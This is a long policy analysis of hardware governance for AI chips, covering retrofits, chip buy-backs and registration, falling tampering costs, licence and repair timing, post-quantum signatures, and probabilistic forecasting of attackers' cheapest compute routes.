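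O'Gara and colleagues conclude that mechanisms that need major changes to the chip are less promising, and that mechanisms owners can add to existing chips are especially valuable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that some mechanisms could be added to existing chips if inspectors had temporary physical access. Petrie and Aarne describe the option of replacing the part that connects a chip to its network with a version that monitors the traffic.

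Retrofitted mechanisms may be easier to defeat, but they could arrive sooner. If compute keeps growing at its current rate, introducing a mechanism a year earlier would leave about 60% less ungoverned compute, which could justify somewhat weaker protection. However, a retrofit only reaches chips whose owners hand them over, and an attacker with unregistered chips would not do so.

### Buying back old chips

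Replacing chips after they have been sold is expensive. Baker and colleagues give the example of 4 million H100s, which would cost $120 billion to replace at $30,000 each. Their example concerns chips with flawed security features, but replacing chips with no such features would cost the same. By one estimate they cite, Nvidia shipped about 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

Newer chips provide the same compute for less money. At the $37,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes for a B200, an H100-equivalent costs about $14,600, so replacing the whole stock at the end of 2025 would have cost about $250 billion for the chips alone. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reports that prices have since gone up for servers containing Nvidia's AI chips. At a 15% higher price, replacing the larger stock that the model gives for the end of 2026 would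 cost about $730 billion.

A buy-back would only have to pay owners what their old chips are still worth to them, not the full cost of replacement. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s, the version of the A100 for China, in 2022 and 2023. Buying them all would cost $1.9 billion at $1,900 each, the second-hand price of one version of the A100 in March 2026, or about $10 billion at the peak Chinese server price. But these chips made up less than 2% of the compute in the legacy stock at the end of 2025. Buying back these chips, the cheapest to buy back, would therefore help limit a small attacker's options but make almost no difference to a large attacker's.

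Selling is also voluntary, so owners who value ungoverned compute highly will keep their chips, and the buyback programme will pay owners who were about to scrap theirs anyway. If the government announces the programme early, owners may hold on to old chips to collect the payment. The government could make the programme compulsory, but it could enforce this only on owners it can find.

### Registering old chips

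Registration costs less because the owner keeps the chip. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), large data centres could stay in place and in private hands while the parties monitored what their chips did. Such monitoring would bring older chips under governance without modifying them.

A register could cover most of the stock quickly. Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Registering and monitoring their chips would shrink the ungoverned stock as much as nearly twelve years of losses at 10% a year. These companies are unlikely to be attackers, but a register would make it harder for their old chips to enter the second-hand market untracked.

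Inspections would be the main running expense. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that they would cost less than, or very roughly as much as, the inspections that states already accept to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The estimate covers the inspectors' budget and the disruption to data centres, but it assumes that the rules apply only to very compute-intensive AI development.

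Older chips are difficult to govern when they are held in small numbers. The draft treaty sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. According to the draft, a lower limit would be harder to enforce. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, but an attacker who needed 100 could split them among seven sites, each below the threshold. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could retroactively trace the owners and locations of many existing chips. Smuggled chips, which make up about 3% of the world's compute by Epoch AI's estimate, would be among the hardest to trace.

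Buy-backs and registration also raise the benchmark for chips that do have mechanisms, just as a crackdown on smuggling does. If a small attacker can buy legacy chips for $15,000 per H100-equivalent and the next cheapest route costs $35,000, protection that costs $20,000 per chip to defeat is enough only until the legacy chips are gone. A government that wants to make legacy chips unavailable sooner therefore has to tell chip designers well in advance, so that they can strengthen the protection in time.

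## How protection weakens after sale and how it can be renewed

Like the cost of the attacker's alternatives, the cost of tampering changes over time. It usually falls, because attackers' fleets grow, their tools get cheaper and knowledge spreads.

### Why tampering gets cheaper

As an attacker's fleet grows, the cost of developing a method is spread over more chips. Code-breaking works the same way, with the cost spread over keys. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated the cost of finding a key for DES, the US encryption standard of the time, by trying every possibility. They estimated that equipment made from off-the-shelf chips would cost about $5,000 per key over its three-year life. Custom chips could reduce this to $38 if the attacker had enough keys to find.

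O'Gara and colleagues report that the laboratory equipment used to examine and alter chips is also getting cheaper. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, attackers can rent some of the most useful equipment for about $100 an hour, and skilled reverse engineers are now the scarce resource. AI systems that do part of these engineers' work would reduce the cost of their labor too. Defenders can use the same systems to look for flaws, but after a chip is sold they can repair only the parts that can still be modified.

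Some trends help the defender. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller features and more layers make it harder to find and reach a particular security circuit. But this helps only with new chips, not those already sold.

The cost of an attack can also fall suddenly. In 1998 a researcher announced a new way to extract secret keys from smartcards, and according to Anderson every card on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable. A chip's protection can even become outdated before the chip goes on sale. In *The role of cost in the integration of security features*, a 2013–14 student essay on smartcards, Anagnostopoulos points out that new attacks inevitably appear during the years it takes to develop a chip.

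The example below uses invented prices to show how quickly a large safety margin can shrink. An attacker buys 5,000 chips with the same protection at the start of each year. Developing a method costs $200 million in the first year and 20% less each year after that. Applying it costs $5,000 per chip at first and falls by 10% a year. As in the earlier example, each chip lasts five years and the benchmark falls by 30% a year.

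| Start of year | Chips held | Tampering cost per chip | Average unlocking value | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | $45,000 | $27,731 | 62% |
| 2 | 10,000 | $20,500 | $18,571 | 10% |
| 3 | 15,000 | $12,583 | $12,244 | 3% |
| 4 | 20,000 | $8,765 | $7,886 | 11% |
| 5 | 25,000 | $6,557 | $4,896 | 34% |

Tampering is never profitable, but in year 3 a 3% increase in the unlocking value would make it so. Most of the early fall in cost comes from the growing fleet. Even if methods had not become cheaper, tampering in year 3 would have cost only $18,333 per chip. The margin recovers later because the benchmark starts falling faster than the tampering cost, so a designer who checked only the first and last years would miss the weakest point, in year 3.

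### Storing chips to unlock later

A buyer who expects tampering to become cheaper could buy governed chips now and store them until a method appears. Spies can similarly store encrypted messages until they can read them. But a secret may be just as valuable ten years later, whereas a stored chip's computing power loses value as newer chips come out. The argument and arithmetic here are original.

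In the five-year example, unlocking a new chip is worth $27,731. If the buyer stores the chip for three years first, it still has all five working years, but unlocking it is worth only $9,512. A buyer who paid more than $9,512 for the chip would then lose money even if tampering were free. If the benchmark tripled from year 3, unlocking the stored chip would be worth $28,535. Storing chips therefore makes more sense as insurance against losing other routes than as a way to wait for cheaper tampering. A state that expects tighter export controls has the strongest reason to store them.

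Waiting for a way to unlock the chips costs an owner much less if they can use them lawfully in the meantime. After three years of licensed work, unlocking a chip is worth only $5,831, but the owner has already had three years of use from it. While waiting, this owner looks like any other customer. When an unlocking method appears, all the chips the owner has accumulated count towards the number needed to break even.

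A designer could discourage storage by making a chip disable itself permanently if it went a year without renewing its licence. The chip would then need a clock and a power source that kept running in storage. The rule would also disable chips that honest owners had stored. If the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had this rule, a long enough customs delay could have disabled them all. A milder rule would require an inspection before a long-stored chip could restart.

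### What can still change after the sale

| Part of the protection | Can it change after sale? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and the rules it enforces | Yes, through a signed update | The chip must receive the update |
| Licence period and conditions | Yes, at the next renewal | Unlocked chips no longer need licences |
| Keys | Only those in rewritable memory | Keys built into circuits are permanent |
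| Reporting and inspection frequency | Yes, by law or agreement | Owners must cooperate |
| Plug-in security modules | Yes, by replacing the module | Someone needs access to the server |
| Enclosure and sensors | No, short of rebuilding the unit | Cost and downtime |
| Circuits in the silicon | No | Only a new chip has new circuits |

The sealed design described earlier, flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), combines both kinds of protection. Petrie and Aarne propose that its supervising processor accept new rules only if a predetermined set of stakeholders approves them. An update could even change who has to approve later ones. The enclosure, however, has to last as built. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per device, the figure a designer needs most.

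Sealing the enclosure also makes repairs difficult, and an enclosure with more chips is more likely to need them. At the 0.82% annual replacement rate for H100s on the Delta cluster, about 95% of enclosures with 72 chips would have at least one failure within five years, compared with 4% of enclosures with a single chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the enclosure.

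*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes licence-checking circuits that are almost entirely fixed. Each one blocks an essential operation unless it has recently received a valid licence. The key for checking licences is part of the circuit, so nobody can alter it, even to replace it after the matching private key leaks. The paper therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

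The design's main aim is to resist a clandestine project to unlock 10,000 or more chips with a budget of $1 billion. That budget comes to $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips and $10,000 per chip for 100,000. If the cost of the same work fell by 20% a year, a project that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $410 million after four years and $134 million after nine.

Some variants of the circuits also wear out with use. One variant reveals part of a stored secret with each licence, and after five years of roughly monthly licences it could have revealed half. At the same rate, nine years of use would reveal 90%. Another variant permanently records every licence it accepts and has room for 2,000, enough for more than five years of daily licences but less than three years at two a day. This capacity is set at manufacture, so it could limit how far a regulator can shorten the licence period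 after sale.

### Making up for weaker hardware

In the design CNAS sketches, a security module stops the chip from working unless it has current firmware and, where required, a current licence, so owners have to install firmware fixes. The licence period limits how long they can delay a fix, because a chip without it cannot renew its licence.

A repair cannot win back a chip that an attacker has already unlocked. Its value lies in limiting how many chips the attacker can unlock before the method stops working. An original formula for that number is

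N = r × (u + d + ℓ)

Here r is the number of chips the attacker can unlock per day, u is the number of days before the defender discovers the method, d is the time needed to write and approve a repair, and ℓ is the licence period. Suppose the attacker can unlock 25 chips a day, the method costs $200 million to develop and $5,000 per chip to apply, and the attacker already has enough chips.

| Days to discovery | Days to repair | Licence period | Chips unlocked | Tampering cost per chip |
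|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 365 days | 11,375 | $22,582 |
| 0 | 90 | 30 days | 3,000 | $71,667 |
| 0 | 90 | 1 day | 2,275 | $92,912 |
| 365 | 90 | 30 days | 12,125 | $21,495 |
| 0 | 180 | 30 days | 5,250 | $43,095 |

Changing from yearly to monthly licences more than triples the cost of tampering. Changing from monthly to daily raises it by only another 30%, because the repair still takes 90 days. If the attacker can keep the method secret for a year, monthly licences protect the chips slightly less well than yearly licences would if the defender discovered it immediately. The formula applies only if an update can fix the flaw and each chip takes time to unlock. If a program could unlock every chip at once, even the fastest repair would come too late.

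Inspections and reporting shorten the time it takes to discover tampering. If an attacker has tampered with 1% of the chips at a site and tampering always leaves visible marks, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If a cheaper seal shows only half of the tampering, they need to check about 600 for the same chance. More inspections can make up for a weaker seal, provided inspectors can reach the chips. CNAS expects that stronger hardware in later generations would make physical inspections less necessary. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing the seals and continuous video used to monitor nuclear material, since most data centres already have cameras.

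Updates can also introduce new weaknesses. Anderson and his students tried from 2000 to 2005 to defeat an IBM security module for banks. They never found a way through its hardware, but they did find flaws in the banking software that ran on it. Visa occasionally required security modules to support new functions, which created new vulnerabilities in all of them. Governed chips could have the same problem if regulators kept adding rules for the firmware to check.

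### Reliability, sovereignty and trust

If licences are short, a fault at the issuer causes an outage for honest owners. The off-switch paper suggests making licences valid for several days, for example, to allow time to restore communications. Daily licences would add fairly little security in the example above and leave almost no time to fix a fault.

Sensors that disable a chip when they detect tampering will sometimes disable one that nobody has tampered with. If false alarms destroyed 1% of an owner's chips each year, an owner with 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose $3 million a year, or 5% of the purchase cost over five years. That would use up the cost increase of roughly 5% that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable when regulation requires the mechanism. Less sensitive sensors would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks. Shipping can also set off an alarm. Anderson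 has bought security modules that arrived dead, and explains that modules that self-destruct when frozen don't reliably survive the cold of an aircraft hold.

Whoever issues the licences can shut down chips in another country. To prevent one government from doing this alone, the off-switch paper proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys. The flexHEG approval rules would give similar protection against unwanted updates. But each additional party can delay an urgent repair. In the last row of the table, an extra 90 days for approval reduces the cost of tampering from $71,667 to $43,095 per chip.

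Buyers may also fear that an update will be used to spy on them. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government access to voice messages. It was never widely adopted, partly because of privacy concerns. CNAS argues that chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and Petrie and Aarne want an open-source design that outsiders can check. Even if its design is open, a chip with embedded off-switches has to send out about 10 kilobytes of data to renew its licences, and this may worry operators who keep their data centres off the internet for security.

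### Fields that already plan for cheaper attacks

Cryptographers have long tried to predict how fast attacks will get cheaper. Silverman's *A Cost-Based Security Analysis of Symmetric and Asymmetric Key Lengths* proposed choosing key sizes by comparing the value of the data with the cost of breaking the key, much like the economic test for chips. Blaze and colleagues considered attackers with budgets from a few hundred dollars to $300 million. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate protection and 90 bits for data that must stay secure for 20 years. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, and each extra bit offsets one such doubling because it doubles the number of keys to try.

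In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul also accounted for growth in attackers' budgets, which they expected to double every ten years. Together, the two trends multiply an attacker's computing power by about 200 each decade. The paper states each assumption as a number that readers can change, which would also suit forecasts of tampering costs.

One of these forecasts was accurate. In 1996, Blaze and colleagues predicted that within ten years, $10,000 worth of equipment would find a DES key in less than a week. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) describes a machine built in 2006 that cost about $10,000 and took 6.4 days to find a key.

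However, the forecast was about trying every key, which depends mainly on the price of computing. Predictions have been less accurate when attackers could find shortcuts. The inventors of RSA, a widely used encryption method, estimated in 1978 that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century of computing. People were factoring numbers of that size after barely a decade. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could upset their projections. Tampering with a chip depends heavily on such ideas, and we have no long record of its cost from which to extrapolate.

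Cryptographers can also add a large safety margin by making a key slightly longer, which takes little extra computing, whereas an enclosure that is twice as hard to defeat may cost much more to build and cool. Cryptographers' practice of setting end dates for their recommendations is easier to copy. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists official recommendations that cover only limited periods, such as 2019 to 2030 for the US standards agency NIST.

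The payment-card industry approves models of PIN terminal for a limited time. A regulator could do the same for governed chips and require more frequent inspections once a design's approval expired. But shops have a reason to replace outdated terminals, because they need the card networks' cooperation to take payments, while an attacker with an unlocked chip has no such reason to replace it. Replacing AI chips would also cost far more than replacing terminals.

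Pay television shows how a service can recover after attackers succeed. The broadcasters' smartcards held several keys or algorithms, and only some were in use at any time. When pirate cards appeared, the broadcaster sent a signal that switched legitimate cards to the reserve keys or algorithms. The pirates' customers then lost their service until someone repeated the attack. Broadcasters could also replace the cards fairly quickly and cheaply.

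A broadcaster can renew its protection by switching to new keys because a pirate's customer still needs the broadcaster's signal every day. An unlocked AI chip needs nothing more from the licence issuer, so switching keys protects only the chips that are still locked. Even those are protected only if the designer built the reserve methods into them before sale.

The history of pay television also shows how losing a lawful alternative can create attackers. Around 1993, British satellite broadcasts of *Star Trek*, which viewers elsewhere in Europe had watched for years, were suddenly encrypted. In some countries, including Germany, viewers could not get the programme legally at any price, and many young computer scientists and engineers began looking for weaknesses in the smartcards. Anderson learned from industry executives that smartcard customers were not willing to pay for serious security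 until about 1995.

### Signature methods fixed in the chip

In the main off-switch design, the chip checks each licence with ECDSA, a common digital signature method that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Governments are urging a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist such computers.

Owners of ordinary computers can usually follow this advice by updating their software. But a chip whose circuits can check only ECDSA signatures will rely on them until it is taken out of service, which could be as late as 2041 for a design begun in December 2026. Anyone who learned to forge the signatures could issue licences for every chip that used the same key, at almost no cost per chip.

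Updates can change licence checks that run in firmware, but only while the chip can still distinguish genuine updates from forged ones. Chips often verify updates using a key or method fixed at manufacture, so this verification needs to be quantum-resistant from the start. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-secure signatures for this purpose.

Replacing ECDSA with one post-quantum method would still leave the chip dependent on a single method, which could also fail. According to Smart and Thomé, two researchers proposed an early scheme from one family of post-quantum methods in 1988, and another researcher broke it in 1995.

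The off-switch paper recommends building several signature methods into each chip, along with some circuits that use no cryptography. An attacker who broke one method would still have to defeat the others. The extra circuits would take little space, since 10,000 of the ECDSA circuits would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. But the designer has to include them before manufacture, when nobody knows which method will fail first.

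## Forecasting the cheapest route several years ahead

The benchmark cost depends on which route turns out to be cheapest and how much compute that route can supply, so forecasting each route separately is not enough to predict it. The procedure below for combining the routes is original, but energy researchers do something similar. *Implications of uncertainty in technology cost projections for least-cost decarbonized electricity systems* uses a deliberately simple model that can run hundreds or thousands of combinations of technology costs and find the cheapest electricity system for each.

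### The procedure

1. Express every route in the same unit, such as dollars per H100-equivalent per year, including running costs. A smuggled chip that costs $35,000, lasts five years and costs $0.40 an hour to run works out at about $10,500 a year. Renting an H100 full time at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600.
2. Give each route a range of possible costs for each future year, with probabilities.
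3. Estimate how much compute each route could supply to this attacker in each year.
4. Draw thousands of scenarios at random. Each scenario is a complete path, with a cost and a supply for every route in every year.
5. For each year of each scenario, start with the cheapest route and add others in order of cost until the attacker has enough. The cost of the last route added is that year's benchmark, unless the compute is worth less than that to the attacker.

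If the benchmark for 2030 is above $15,000 in 300 of 1,000 scenarios, the forecast probability of that outcome is 30%. The designer can calculate the probability of each switch point in the same way, by counting the scenarios in which one route replaces another in a given year.

Each scenario has to be a complete path over several years because the value of unlocking a chip is the sum of the savings in those years. If the designer drew each year independently, expensive years would tend to cancel out cheap ones, and the range for the total would be too narrow. When Epoch AI split 2025 into three periods to estimate smuggling, it avoided this problem by applying the same random shock to all three.

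### Manufacturing costs

Forecasters usually predict the cost of domestic chips with an experience curve, which relates a product's cost to the amount produced so far. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A general form of Moore's law is simpler and assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

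In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six rules for forecasting technology costs on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

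Forecast errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth when costs follow Moore's law with random changes each year:

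variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula predicts the squared error in the forecast of the logarithm of cost. K is the typical size of the random yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from random changes that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. In tests on 53 technologies, the actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, because random changes in successive years tended to go in the same direction.

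*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to Wright's law and allowed for this tendency. The table applies the paper's simplified formula to four products from its data. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall between the forecast divided by the error factor and the forecast multiplied by it.

| Product | Average fall in cost per year | Error factor after 5 years | Error factor after 10 years |
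|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Hard disks | 45% | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Solar panels | 11% | 1.5 | 1.8 |

If DRAM's price kept falling at its average rate, it would be 11% of its starting level after five years, with a two-thirds chance of being between 4% and 31%. These forecasts rest on 19 to 41 years of data, but Chinese AI chips have a much shorter price history. With only five yearly changes, the five-year error factor for a product as volatile as DRAM would be about four.

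Lafond and colleagues found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though their Wright's law forecasts used the actual production figures for the years being forecast. A designer would have to forecast production as well. The two laws usually give similar forecasts because production usually grows at a steady rate. The forecasts can differ widely when it doesn't, as with Huawei's output, which may barely grow between 2026 and 2028.

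The designer also has to decide whose production to count when forecasting costs. If CXMT's wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory rise steadily to the levels Epoch AI expects, its cumulative output will grow about sevenfold in 2027 and 2028. DRAM's cost has historically fallen by 38% with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, CXMT's costs would fall by 73% if they depended on its own cumulative output, but by 38% if they depended on worldwide cumulative output and that only doubled. *The structure of technological learning* found the same problem with equipment for making hydrogen, where equally defensible models gave materially different forecasts from the same learning rate.

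All these curves describe technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. The curves also don't predict shortages, so the designer has to forecast the mark-up on scarce chips separately.

### Asking experts

Experts can help where there is little data, but they tend to be too sure of their forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Forecasts based on Wright's or Moore's law were closer than those of experts, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often.

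Nearly all the forecasts in that comparison were too pessimistic about progress, regardless of method. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts were slightly too optimistic at long horizons, though the error wasn't statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. A designer therefore has no general correction to apply to forecasts for chips.

Experts seem to do better when they judge a technology's characteristics instead of its future price. In a method described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex each component was and how much customisation it needed, then converted the answers into learning rates using data on other technologies. When they checked the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. By analogy, a designer could ask memory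 engineers how hard it is to stack dies reliably, since they know more about that than about the price of a Chinese AI chip in 2031.

### Rules that change suddenly

None of these tests covered government policy, which can open or close a route within days. Chatham House calls recent US chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The administration relaxed controls on the H200 but put a 25% tariff on it, while Congress was trying to tighten controls. A model that treats each route as open or closed, with a chance of switching each year, would describe such changes better than a smooth trend.

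Suppose a route is closed to large buyers today. Each year, it has a 25% chance of reopening if closed and a 30% chance of closing if open. The chance that it is open is 25% after one year, 36% after two and 41% after three, and eventually settles at 45%. The current rule is therefore useful for forecasting the next year or two but of little use for forecasting the later years of a chip's life.

The designer should keep the two possibilities separate rather than average them. If renting costs $10,000 when it is open and the alternative costs $20,000, the benchmark will be one of those two figures. Protection that costs $15,000 to defeat will be more than enough if renting is open and much too weak if it is closed.

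The yearly probabilities are hard to estimate. US and Chinese chip policy had eight notable changes between April 2025 and November 2026, or nearly five a year, but most affected only some routes and some attackers. A designer could start with how often each route has opened and closed, ask experts to adjust the figures, and then test how much the result depends on the adjusted figures.

### Why the cheapest route costs less than its forecast

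Suppose there are two independent routes, each of which will cost either 1 or 3 with equal probability. Each costs 2 on average. But the attacker can wait to see which is cheaper, and pays 3 only if both are expensive, which happens a quarter of the time. The average benchmark is therefore

¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5

The average cost of whichever route turns out cheapest can never be higher than the lowest average cost among the individual routes. A designer who forecasts each route separately and takes the lowest average will therefore usually overestimate what the cheapest route will cost on average, and the error grows with the number of independent routes. For example, if each route is independently equally likely to cost 1 or 3, every route averages 2, but the cheapest of three averages 1.25 and the cheapest of four averages 1.125.

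The routes are rarely independent, though. If the same enforcement drive determines whether both are expensive or both are cheap, the attacker gains nothing from having a choice, and the average benchmark is 2. In general, the average benchmark is 1.5 + ρ/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two costs, from −1 to 1. The chance of the designer's worst case, in which both routes cost 3, rises from 25% when the costs are independent to 50% when they always move together.

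The US rule of November 2026 was a shared shock of this kind, since it made both renting and smuggling harder. Controls can also have wider effects than their text suggests. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* that US export controls led to a broad decoupling of American and Chinese supply chains. Affected suppliers also became less likely to take on Chinese customers that the controls did not target, probably for fear that those customers would re-export the goods.

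Demand also links the routes, because buyers who lose access to one will turn to the others and bid up their prices. Meng and colleagues name correlations between technologies as a topic for further research, so even the better-studied field of energy has no standard method to copy.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An attacker needs 5,000 H100-equivalents, and all costs are per H100-equivalent per year.

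| Route | If open or cheap | If closed or expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy chips | $6,000, for up to 1,000 | Always available |
| Renting abroad | $10,000, no limit | $10,000, for up to 700 |
| Smuggled chips | $12,000, for up to 6,000 | $12,000, for up to 2,000 |
| Domestic chips | $8,000, no limit | $20,000, no limit |

Legacy chips are the cheapest route in every scenario, but they never set the benchmark because there are too few of them. If domestic chips are cheap, the benchmark is $8,000. If they are expensive, it is $10,000 while renting is open, $12,000 if only smuggling is open, and $20,000 if both are closed. In that last case, the first three routes together supply 3,700 units, so the attacker has to buy domestic chips for the other 1,300.

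In the table, renting and smuggling are each closed half the time, and the chance that domestic chips are cheap rises from 10% in 2028 to 80% in 2032. The table compares the results when renting and smuggling close independently with the results when they always close together.

| Year | Chance that domestic chips are cheap | Average benchmark, independent | Average benchmark, together | Chance of $20,000, independent | Chance of $20,000, together |
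|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | $12,500 | $14,300 | 22.5% | 45% |
| 2030 | 40% | $11,000 | $12,200 | 15% | 30% |
| 2032 | 80% | $9,000 | $9,400 | 5% | 10% |

Correlation between the routes raises the average benchmark by at most 14%, but it doubles the chance of the highest benchmark. A designer who reported only the average could hardly tell whether the routes were correlated.

A real forecast would use continuous ranges and let costs and supplies vary from year to year. The designer could check the forecasting procedure by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues did. Given only what people knew at the end of 2024, it should assign a reasonable probability to what happened by the end of 2026, including the reopening of H200 sales and the limit on renting.

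### When one route overtakes another

Farmer and Lafond also show how to calculate the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another in a given year. They compared solar panels with an imaginary competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not expected to get cheaper. The most likely date for solar to become cheaper was about 11 years away however volatile the competitor's cost was, but greater volatility widened the range of possible dates.

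The same method can estimate when domestic chips will become cheaper than smuggled ones. Suppose domestic compute costs twice as much as smuggled compute today and its cost falls by about 18% a year, while the cost of smuggled compute has no trend. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, and their fitted line suggests a volatility K of about 0.17 for domestic chips. The example assumes a K of 0.20 for smuggled chips, five past yearly cost changes for each, and independence between the two costs.

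| Years from now | Chance that domestic compute is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 8 | 78% |

The two trend lines cross after about three and a half years, but there is a 25% chance that domestic compute is already cheaper after two years and a 22% chance that it is still more expensive after eight. A designer who planned around the crossing date would ignore most of the likely outcomes. The true spread is probably wider, because this calculation leaves out the tendency of random changes to continue in the same direction.

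In a related forecast, Ansari estimates that chipmaking will no longer be concentrated enough to support hardware governance by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic case. Ansari gives no probabilities for these dates, so they are more useful for checking a forecast than as inputs to one. Even on the fastest schedule, chips from a design begun in December 2026 would still be in service around 2032.

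### How controls change the alternatives

Chip controls can make the alternatives cheaper in the long run by encouraging investment in them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that restricting China's access to AI chips strengthens its economic incentive to build a supply chain free of American technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research by CSIS on "design-out" responses, in which Chinese firms replace American components in their products.

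Ansari summarises a game-theoretic model of this effect by Yoon and colleagues, *Export controls and strategic adaptation in global supply chains* (2026). In the model, overly strict controls can speed up innovation in the rival country, and overly lenient ones allow persistent circumvention. Controls work best when the government calibrates enforcement and keeps compliance costs manageable for the firms it regulates. A designer would need data on investment and output to estimate how much strict controls speed up a rival's innovation in AI chips.

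Governance mechanisms might have a similar effect if buyers avoid chips that a foreign government could switch off. Suppose a buyer expects a 10% chance each year that the issuer will permanently stop renewing a chip's licence. Over five years, the buyer can expect about 3.7 years of use, so would pay about 36% more for an equally fast domestic chip without that risk. The extra sales would help domestic manufacturers expand.

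China's treatment of Nvidia is the best evidence so far. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, then partly relaxed its position on the H200 in July 2026. According to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026), companies had to say how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000. Beijing wanted to meet strong demand for AI while protecting China's chip industry and addressing cybersecurity concerns. *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) reported that companies could use the H200s only for training and had to run finished models on Chinese chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing was easing a temporary bottleneck in training and still wanted self-sufficiency.

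Deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips to China were still small in August (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). US licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, but most of those chips have to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Chinese companies themselves still wanted Nvidia's chips. Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that the 200,000 under discussion was less than half of what they had asked for. Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, attributes much of the appeal to Nvidia's software. Government policy therefore seems to have held back purchases much more than buyers' fears did. But this is only indirect evidence about governed chips, because the H200 does not need an operating licence. Companies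 eager to buy it might be less keen on a chip that Washington could disable.

There are other reasons to doubt that governance mechanisms would speed up Chinese chipmaking much. China has had a strong incentive to make its own chips since the first export controls in 2022, so a mechanism might add little to it. Ansari quotes AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield's 2025 judgement that Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". Mechanisms could even reduce the incentive by making more exports possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that chips with limited networking could go to countries that would not be allowed normal ones.

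A designer can include the effect in the scenarios by making domestic costs fall faster after controls tighten. If domestic compute costs $20,000 a year today and gets 20% cheaper each year, it will cost about $6,600 a year after five years. If tighter controls speed the decline to 25% a year, it will cost about $4,700, or 28% less. The same controls could raise the benchmark at first by closing other routes, and lower it later in the chip's life. Since nobody has measured the effect well, the designer should run the forecast with and without it.

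### Signs that a switch is near

Some prices and waiting times change before one route replaces another as the cheapest. Each can also change for other reasons, so the designer should look for several changes that suggest the same shift.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Resale mark-ups on smuggled chips rise | Smuggled supply is running short | Buyers are stockpiling before a new rule |
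| Waiting times for domestic chips get shorter | The domestic shortage is ending | Customers have cancelled orders |
| Foreign data centres charge Chinese customers more than others | The rental route is closing | Chinese customers want shorter contracts |
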